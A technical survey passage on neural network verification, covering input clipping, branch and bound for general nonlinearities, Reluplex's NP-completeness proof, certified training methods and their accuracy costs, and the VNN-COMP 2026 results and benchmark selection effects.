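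### Clipping the input region

A bound that fails on a whole case may still prove the property for part of it. On the example network, the first linear bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, fails on the square as a whole but proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 is at most 0.5. A new bound on the remaining strip, where x1 is between 0.5 and 1, gives y ≤ 2.4, so the verifier has proved the query without any split.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea throughout the search. Its relaxed clipping shrinks the box as in the example and re-evaluates the stored linear bounds of all hidden neurons on the smaller box. Most verifiers with ReLU splitting keep the hidden neurons' initial bounds during the search, because recomputing them for each case takes too long. In one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing the bounds by full backward substitution can take ten seconds per case,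 while re-evaluating the stored bounds takes 0.3 seconds.

Complete clipping is more precise. It bounds selected hidden neurons over the part of the box that satisfies a linear constraint, such as one assumed in a split. With one constraint, this is the same kind of problem as maximising x1 + 0.5·x2 above. The bound changes direction only at values of β that make a coefficient zero, in that case 0.5 and 1, so the verifier can find the best β by sorting these values. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time.

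Clipping's effect on running time varied. On lsnc, a benchmark of control problems, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142.3 million to 5.3 million, but the total time only from 115 to 84 seconds. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took 80% longer. Relaxed clipping with the steps reordered was 26% faster than no clipping. Clipping helped most on hard control problems. For a simulated quadrotor drone, alpha-beta-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping, after more than a billion cases.

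Clip-and-Verify also proved more instances on the two large image benchmarks. The last row gives the number of instances for which attacks found no counterexample.

| Method | cifar100 (of 200) | tinyimagenet (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta-CROWN | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 121 | 138 |
| Clip-and-Verify with beta-CROWN | 126 | 140 |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | 131 | 144 |
| Not refuted | 168 | 157 |

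BICCOS did slightly worse in these runs than in its original experiments, so differences of two or three instances between methods may not mean much. Ladner and colleagues (2026) list beta-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among the components of alpha-beta-CROWN. The tool also uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks.

### Networks without ReLUs

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on each side, but a sigmoid or a sine stays curved however often the verifier splits it, and zero may be a poor place to split. Shi, Jin and colleagues developed GenBaB for such functions in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024). Before any query, GenBaB considers many possible input intervals of a function and, for each one, finds the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. It stores these points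 in a table and looks them up during the search.

GenBaB also handles operations with two inputs, such as the multiplications in transformers. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, it raised the share of proved instances from 4% to 60%. But there is no longer a limit on the number of splits, because the verifier cannot run out of neurons to split. Enough splits should eventually prove a property that holds with some margin, though the search may never finish if the true minimum is exactly at the threshold.

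Akinwande and colleagues apply the same principle to controllers, splitting both the neurons and the intermediate states of the physical system.

### Reluplex and the proof of NP-completeness

Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, one of the first complete verifiers for ReLU networks, in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a classical algorithm for linear programs that repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex treats each neuron's input z and output h as separate variables and at first ignores the rule h = ReLU(z). Once it has values that satisfy all the linear constraints, it looks for neurons that break this rule and changes z or h to repair them. A repair can break another constraint, which Reluplex must then repair. It splits a neuron into its two states only after repairing it several times, so it leaves many neurons unsplit.

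Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, and some properties took hours to check. With relaxed clipping, alpha-beta-CROWN now proves 139 properties of these networks in about 150 seconds in total.

The same work contains a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula such as

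(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d).

3-SAT is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. An algorithm that did could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly too.

To turn a formula into a network, give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A compact version of the encoding needs two kinds of terms:

- For each clause, one ReLU that detects when the clause is false. For "a or b or not c" it is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which equals ReLU(c − a − b). If all inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 0 otherwise.
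- For each variable, the term a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is the distance from a to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. It is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1.

The network's output t is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the property "t is positive for all inputs" is false if and only if the formula has a solution. The network has one hidden layer and is not much larger than the formula. A verifier that could quickly decide every such property could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

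The other half of the proof shows that verification is no harder than the problems in NP. If a counterexample exists, a list of the neurons active in it is enough to confirm this by solving a single linear program. No equally quick check is known for true properties. A finished search tree proves that a property holds, but the tree can be exponentially large.

Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no complete verifier for ReLU networks can decide every query in time polynomial in the size of the network, however good its relaxation or its choice of splits. All known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case.

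The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, including ones whose weights encode a logical puzzle, so it does not show that typical queries are hard. Training may never produce networks like these, and only experiments can show how hard queries on trained networks are in practice. GCP-CROWN's results on oval20 show that a whole set of such queries can be easy, even though BaBSR timed out on more than a third of them. Other trained networks are still difficult, since the table above includes 37 cifar100 instances that nobody has proved or refuted.

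### What "complete" means under a time limit

In practice, every run has a time limit. At VNN-COMP 2026, the limits for all instances of a benchmark could add up to at most six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes each for a benchmark with 100 instances. A complete verifier that reaches the limit returns no verdict, just like an incomplete one whose bound is too loose, but the complete verifier might still succeed with more time.

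It is hard to predict how much more computation a complete answer will need. On CIFAR-10 Base, beta-CROWN examined about 1,760 cases per second. At that rate, checking every combination of active and inactive states would take about ten minutes for 20 neurons, a week for 30 and 20 years for 40. A verifier ten times as fast could handle only about three more neurons in the same time. On hard queries, cuts, learned clauses and clipping can help much more than faster hardware because they can remove many combinations at once.

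## Training networks so that they can be verified

Whether a verifier can prove a property depends on the network as much as on the verifier. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, in several ways on CIFAR-10 and tested its local robustness at ε = 2/255, or two brightness steps. After adversarial training, strong attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images, but the complete verifier MN-BaB could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. After training with MTL-IBP, attacks failed on slightly fewer images, 67.69%, but the verifier proved robustness for 64.41%, leaving only about 3% undecided.

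MTL-IBP is a form of certified training, which means training a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness.

### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the correct class's score falls relative to the others. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins between these scores. With two classes and a margin m, it is

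loss = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

To make a network robust, training should reduce the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss at any input in the ε-box. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so training needs a substitute. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss at the input it finds. Certified training in its basic form computes a guaranteed lower bound on each margin and puts these bounds into the loss formula. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call the result the verified loss. The three are always in this order:

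adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

For example, suppose the attack finds an input with a margin of 0.5, the smallest margin in the box is 0.3, and the verifier's lower bound is −0.4. The corresponding losses are 0.47, 0.55 and 0.91. The bound is a function of the weights, so the training algorithm can compute how each weight affects it and adjust the weights to raise it.

### From IBP to MTL-IBP

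Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes the verified loss with interval analysis. Training on the full box from the start is unstable, so IBP gradually increases ε from 0 to its final value and at first mixes in the ordinary loss. This schedule originally took hundreds of passes over the training data. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened it with better initial weights, an extra penalty term and normalisation layers.

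CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the hidden neurons and backward substitution only for the output. Its running time therefore grows linearly with the network's depth rather than quadratically. In the original version, training gradually shifts from the tighter bounds this produces to pure interval bounds.

Later methods no longer require the training loss to be an upper bound on the worst case. This does not make the final proofs unsound, because the loss only guides training and a sound verifier checks the finished network. SABR, from 2023, runs an attack and then computes interval bounds for a small box around the input it found, instead of the whole ε-box. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, takes a weighted average:

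loss = (1 − α)·(adversarial loss) + α·(verified loss).

In the example above, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, above the worst case of 0.55, while α = 0.01 gives 0.48, below it. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best balance between accuracy and provable robustness with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and with α around 0.5 at ε = 8/255. They suggest that large perturbations need a larger α because branch and bound is less effective against them.

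The α that brings the training loss closest to the true worst case does not necessarily train the best network. De Palma and colleagues used branch and bound to estimate the worst-case loss on 100 validation images. The networks with the best results had training losses above this estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

### What training changes inside the network

Training can tighten interval bounds by shrinking weights or switching neurons off, but both limit what the network can compute.

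Certified training also leaves fewer unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons on MNIST by running the network on 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image and counting the neurons that switched state. At ε = 0.1, IBP left about a third as many as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. Sampling can miss unstable neurons, but on the certified networks the counts came close to the upper bounds from interval analysis. Reducing unstable neurons by this much greatly limits the number of cases a complete verifier may have to examine.

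*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures how tight the interval bounds are by comparing them with the best possible box. IBP training brings the bounds closer to that box, especially when it trains with large boxes, but it also severely restricts the weights. Certified training gives better results when the network is made wider, but not when it is made deeper.

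Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. At small radii, Mao and colleagues found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. These networks need a stronger verifier to finish the proof. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists results for the original MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, bound propagation alone certified 51.35% of the images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, branch and bound raised the figure only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

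### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations are usually worse for training, even though they prove more properties of a given network. The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, using the same relaxation for training and verification. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of the share of images certified at each radius.

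| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation treats the affine layers exactly, as zonotopes do, but replaces each unstable ReLU with an interval. Intervals gave the best result in five of six combinations of dataset and network, and CROWN-IBP was ahead by 0.7 points in the sixth.

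Training with hBox fails to find good weights that must exist. Because hBox is a strictly tighter relaxation than intervals, it certifies every image that intervals certify on the same network. This includes the network on which intervals certify the most images, so the best network for hBox must have at least as many certified images.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that some relaxations make the loss discontinuous, so a tiny change in a weight can make it jump. An example is a network with one neuron, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the weight to be trained. When w is negative, CROWN's lower line has slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 1 on y. When w is between 0 and 1, the slope is 1 and the bound is w. An optimiser minimising this bound from w = 0.5 lowers w, and the bound falls towards 0. As soon as w drops below 0, the bound jumps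 to 1 and stops changing with w, so the optimiser is stuck at a worse value than it started with.

The second reason is sensitivity. When the first layer's weights change linearly, interval bounds are piecewise linear. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) also depends on the weights, so the bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow with every layer. For a network with three weight layers of 100 neurons each, the worst-case degree is 60,000. Such a function can have many local minima where training gets stuck.

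Every tighter relaxation in the table has at least one of these defects. DeepZ is continuous but sensitive, hBox is discontinuous but not sensitive, and CROWN is both discontinuous and sensitive. This fits the results, but the relaxations also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each defect matters. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to modify the relaxations to remove the defects, but improving one property often made another worse, and no modified version outperformed intervals.

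A later method, from *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024), changes the loss instead of the relaxation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the one-neuron example, this turns the jump at w = 0 into a slope, so the gradient reflects the change in loss before the optimiser reaches the jump. The noise must be large enough to remove the bad minima but small enough not to flatten the good ones.

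In one comparison using ordinary gradients, training with intervals certified 91.23% of images and training with DeepPoly certified 90.04%. With smoothing, DeepPoly did better, certifying 91.88% against 90.46% for intervals. This supports the view that the optimisation caused DeepPoly's lower result with ordinary gradients, although its lead over the best interval result is only 0.65 points. DeepPoly also takes far more computation per training step.

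Tighter bounds may also be more useful at small radii. Jovanović and colleagues tested only large radii, 0.3 and 8/255. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned the methods in 2026, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, five percentage points more than IBP. Its best settings at that radius kept much of the tighter bound until the end of training. At 8/255, the best settings phased out the tighter bound almost completely, and CROWN-IBP was no better than IBP.

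### The accuracy cost

Kaulen and colleagues searched over many settings for each method, because every method can trade standard accuracy, measured on unaltered images, for certified accuracy. They list two settings per method for comparison with earlier work. The table shows the setting with the higher certified accuracy and lists standard accuracy first. All networks use the CNN-7 architecture.

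| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Mao and colleagues report that, with ordinary training, the same architecture reaches a standard accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore about 11 points lower at 2/255 and 37 points lower at 8/255. The drop can be small on easier tasks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 99.18% with MTL-IBP and 99.50% with ordinary training.

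At 8/255, the newer methods have improved standard accuracy by a few points but not raised certified accuracy above that of well-tuned IBP. SortNet, a specialised architecture, does better, with 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy in the comparison by De Palma and colleagues.

Some images seem to be hard for every certified training method. Mao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, each with a different method, and the verifier could not certify 452 of the 10,000 test images for any of the six. If the networks failed independently, almost no images would fail for all six.

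Published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the search for CIFAR-10 settings with separate validation images and got worse results in almost every case. They treat differences of up to half a point as noise.

### Six networks and 2,994 timeouts

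For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on each network for all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest certified accuracy a perfect verifier could reach.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
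| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

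The 66.04% result at 2/255 is 1.5 points above the best result in the previous table. The TinyImageNet networks fall short of that table's 30.67%, and SortNet's 40.39% is still higher than either result at 8/255.

About 5% of the 60,000 queries (2,994) timed out, and these alone took up to 35 days of computation. The competition's benchmark has 60 queries from these networks, including 18 of those that timed out. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a growing bottleneck for certified training, because a more robust network has limited practical value if nobody can verify its robustness in a reasonable time.

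The two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 show the problem most clearly. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but it also has more than twice as many timeouts. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard network's from 66.04% to 72.62%, so either network could be the more robust one.

Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that a verifier can check quickly, rather than using longer time limits to verify the last few images. When they reduced the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, they still identified the same settings as the best tradeoffs. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

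At 8/255, the network's lack of robustness is a bigger obstacle than verification. The standard CNN-7 correctly classifies 57.19% of the unaltered images, but it would be robust on only 36.83% even if every timeout turned out to be provable. For the difference, about 20% of the images, the verifier found counterexamples, which better verification cannot remove.

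## What the VNN-COMP competitions have verified

In most of the experiments described so far, the people who invented a method also chose the networks, the radii and the tools to compare it with. At VNN-COMP, many teams run their verifiers on the same queries, with the same time limits, on machines that cost about the same to rent. Its yearly reports are the broadest record of what verifiers can do, but the percentages in them depend heavily on how the queries were chosen.

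### Rules and scoring

A benchmark is a set of related instances, usually a few networks with a list of properties for each. Research groups and companies propose the benchmarks, and many of them also enter a tool. Since 2024, the entrants have voted on the proposals. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote to have it scored. It goes to the extended track, which has its own ranking, if it gets fewer votes but at least one.

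The organisers run every tool themselves on Amazon's cloud. In 2026, each team could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one of two machines with fewer processors and a GPU. Such machines cost about three dollars an hour in 2022, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). The proposer of a benchmark sets its time limits. In the 2026 regular track, the limits added up to 132 hours, or an average of 141 seconds per instance. A tool that used all of this time would cost about $400 to run at the 2022 price.

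A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, with negative totals counted as zero. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore has the same weight as one with 1,080. On one benchmark with 60 instances in 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 59 and gave one wrong answer, for a total of 440 points. Another tool, Vibecheck, solved 53 and made no mistakes, so its 530 points became the top score of 100 and alpha-beta-CROWN received 83.

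Speed now affects a tool's score only through the time limits. In 2022, the fastest tool on each instance received two extra points and the second fastest received one extra point. The organisers dropped this bonus in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, but in 2022 and 2025 they had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test instances. The team behind NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, uses different sequences of analyses for different benchmarks, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A verifier run on a new network with its default settings may perform worse than users would expect from the competition.

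### From 2020 to 2025

The 2020 competition included MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, and CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. In 2021, the organisers introduced common file formats for networks and properties. That year's oval21 benchmark has networks with 3,172 to 6,756 neurons.

The networks were much larger in 2022, when 11 tools competed on 12 scored benchmarks. One network for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had 286,820 ReLUs. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tasks also became more varied. In one benchmark, the tools had to determine whether a network that marks the outline of a car would still label at least 90% of the pixels correctly after small changes to the image. Another covered networks that predict where a record is stored in a database.

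Later competitions added object detectors, traffic sign classifiers, vision transformers and networks that plan the flow of power through an electricity grid. The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew during the evaluation.

Alpha-beta-CROWN won in 2022, 2025 and 2026. It solved 950 instances in 2022 and 3,164 in the regular track in 2026, but most of the benchmarks changed in between, so these figures do not measure progress. Müller et al. and Ladner et al. both suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

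Some of the ACAS Xu queries originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per query. Both the algorithms and the hardware have changed since the original runs, so this rough comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from better methods.

### The 2026 results

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances:

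| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Total solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
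| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

The "proved" column uses the official count, which includes answers that are not proofs. For example, SobolBox draws samples and searches for extreme outputs, so its 204 entries are well-supported guesses. Agate, an early prototype, scored zero because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

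The highest possible score was 2,400. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, including every instance on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and had the best or joint best score on 21 benchmarks. Five image classifier benchmarks accounted for 190 of the 209 instances it did not solve. The largest group, 77 instances, came from the vision transformer benchmark, on which ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances.

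In the extended track, which had six benchmarks and 245 instances, alpha-beta-CROWN received the full 600 points. Vibecheck was second with 574 and PyRAT third with 478. Most of alpha-beta-CROWN's answers were counterexamples (154 of 245), and on three of the six benchmarks no tool proved any property.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines many of the methods from earlier sections, including zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound on a GPU. It matched alpha-beta-CROWN's score on 13 benchmarks, scored higher on two and scored lower on nine. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

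Bak is an experienced developer of verifiers who wrote nnenum, which came fourth in 2022, and he is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck's second place is therefore better evidence of what experts can build with a coding agent in two months than of what a newcomer could build. Vibecheck also uses mostly published methods, although its developers think that their branch-and-bound solver may be new.

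Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and finally with alpha-CROWN. It never splits a query and ran on the machine without a GPU, but it still solved 1,551 instances, or 46%.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On these benchmarks, a standard attack can usually refute a false property, while most proofs needed more than a single round of linear bounds. The 27% probably understates what linear bounds can do without splitting, because SuperSimple solved nothing on eight benchmarks, and slow hardware or an unsupported layer type may have caused some of those failures.

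Kaulen also intended SuperSimple to reveal benchmarks that have become too easy. On a benchmark of networks that recognise malware, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 150, so the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing leading verifiers.

### Seven benchmarks in detail

The table lists the size of the networks, the number of inputs that can vary (the effective input dimension) and the largest change allowed in each of those inputs. The last column gives the result of the best tool on that benchmark. A dash means the published benchmark description does not give the figure.

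| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Allowed change | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | fixed ranges of flight data | 186 of 186 (139 proved, 47 refuted) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 1/255 | 160 of 200, or 80% (127 proved, 33 refuted) |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 1/255 | 178 of 200, or 89% (139 proved, 39 refuted) |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from 1 to at least 95,000 | – | 18 of 18 (all proved) |
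| YOLO | – | 8,112 | – | 66 of 72, or 91.7% (all proved) |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 1 to 15 | 36 of 45, or 80% (all refuted) |
| Certified training | – | 3,072 or more | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 38 of 60, or 63.3% (27 proved, 11 refuted) |

Vibecheck had the best result on TinyImageNet, one instance ahead of alpha-beta-CROWN. Alpha-beta-CROWN was best or joint best on the other six.

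Some of the sizes are uncertain. Müller and colleagues list four times as many parameters for the same CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, but their figures may be file sizes in bytes, since each parameter usually takes up four. Ladner and colleagues give the TinyImageNet input as 64 by 64 pixels with three colours, or 12,288 values. The figure of 9,408 would fit images cropped to 56 by 56 pixels.

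**VGG-16** is by far the largest network in the table, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. An image has 150,528 input values, three for each of 224 by 224 pixels. Some instances allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to a large part of the image. The largest instance in 2022 allowed changes to just over 95,000 values, because a problem with the software that read the property files ruled out changes to the whole image. According to the 2026 description, the properties go up to all 150,528 values.

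Neither description gives the number of changeable pixels for each instance, so it is unclear how many of the 18 involve only a few. The radius is also missing from both. The result shows that linear bounds can work on a network of this size even when tens of thousands of inputs vary, but not that VGG-16 is robust at a commonly used radius such as 1/255. Vibecheck proved 16 of the properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each, so several tools could prove most of them.

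To make verification easier, the alpha-beta-CROWN team replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a widely used object detector, with a much smaller network trained on adversarial examples. The input is an image of 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires only that at least one bounding box still identifies the same object with enough confidence, whatever the other boxes do. The 66 proofs therefore do not apply to a detector in a real vehicle.

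**Traffic signs.** This benchmark uses three binarised networks, in which many weights and neuron outputs can only be −1 or 1. The most accurate one classifies 96% of German traffic signs correctly. For each network, the proposers picked three images and tested each at five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness steps out of 255), which gives 45 properties. No tool has proved any of them, but Alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.

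A counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius for the same image, so the 36 results come from at most nine images and are not independent. The results show that these networks are fragile on most of the queries, but nine queries remain unresolved.

Binarised networks are also difficult to bound. When a ReLU's input interval crosses zero, the gap between the upper and lower lines shrinks as the interval narrows. A neuron that outputs −1 or 1 jumps by 2 at zero, so the gap remains at least 2 however narrow the interval is. This may partly explain why there are no proofs.

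### How the choice of queries affects the percentages

For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the proposers removed every image on which plain CROWN could prove robustness. In 2022, they also removed images that the network misclassified or on which an attack succeeded. The current CIFAR-100 version keeps images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help catch wrong answers. The 80% and 89% in the table are therefore shares of a set of mostly hard cases, not of all test images.

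The certified accuracy behind these figures can be estimated. According to Müller and colleagues, the TinyImageNet network classifies 35.0% of the test images correctly. An attack fails on 21.9% of the images, and plain CROWN proves robustness for 13.5%, which leaves 8.3% as hard cases. In 2026, the best tool proved 139 of the 161 instances that it did not refute, or 86%. If the same rate applies to all hard cases, the certified accuracy is about 13.5% + 0.86 × 8.3%, or 21%, even though 89% of the benchmark's instances were solved. The same calculation gives about 37% for the two CIFAR-100 networks.

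The low figure for certified training, 63.3%, has a similar explanation. Kaulen included 18 queries that had timed out in his own run of alpha-beta-CROWN and another 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The average limit in the competition was six minutes. These queries were deliberately difficult, and a typical query on these networks is much easier. The selection put alpha-beta-CROWN at a disadvantage because it included queries the tool had failed to solve, but alpha-beta-CROWN still came first.

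Benchmark proposers also influence difficulty through training. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, they mixed adversarial and certified training because certified training alone gave inaccurate networks that interval analysis could easily verify, while adversarial training alone gave networks that no verifier could handle. The results show that verification can work on networks with millions of parameters that were trained partly to be verifiable, but they provide little evidence about ordinarily trained networks of the same size.

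An instance counts as solved if a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. On a benchmark from the CORA developers, the best tools solved 152 of 180 instances (84%), with only 25 proofs and 127 counterexamples. An attack could find many of those counterexamples within the average time limit of 30 seconds. The number of proofs is therefore the better measure of how often verifiers can guarantee robustness.

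The input region may also be tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves or turns slightly. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 instances, 93 of them with a proof. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and the rotations 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera would move much further in normal use.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One benchmark connects a network that generates images of a road to another that estimates the distance of the vehicle in the image. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and two tools solved 20 of the 21 instances. Another benchmark, on the stability of a drone's controller, uses a network that Ladner and colleagues list as having only 275 parameters and six inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck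 proved all 68 of its true properties, and no other tool proved any.

The overall counts depend on the mix of benchmarks. Almost a third of the regular instances, 1,080 of 3,373, come from one benchmark of small text classifiers. Without it, alpha-beta-CROWN's share of solved instances falls only from 94% to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls from 46% to 32%.

The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. This could favour its tool, because a team is likely to propose networks that its own software supports. However, all three benchmarks on which alpha-beta-CROWN did not get the top score were among these seven.

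### Is one verifier best for everything?

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a user could simply choose alpha-beta-CROWN, as the rankings suggest. The study ran eight complete verifiers with default settings, as someone who doesn't tune the tools would, and allowed one hour per query. It checked local robustness on 100 images for each of 79 networks from the literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time.

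The table shows how many queries each verifier solved on networks with only ReLU activations, at a radius of 0.012, or about three brightness steps. Each column has 2,500 queries.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
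| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |

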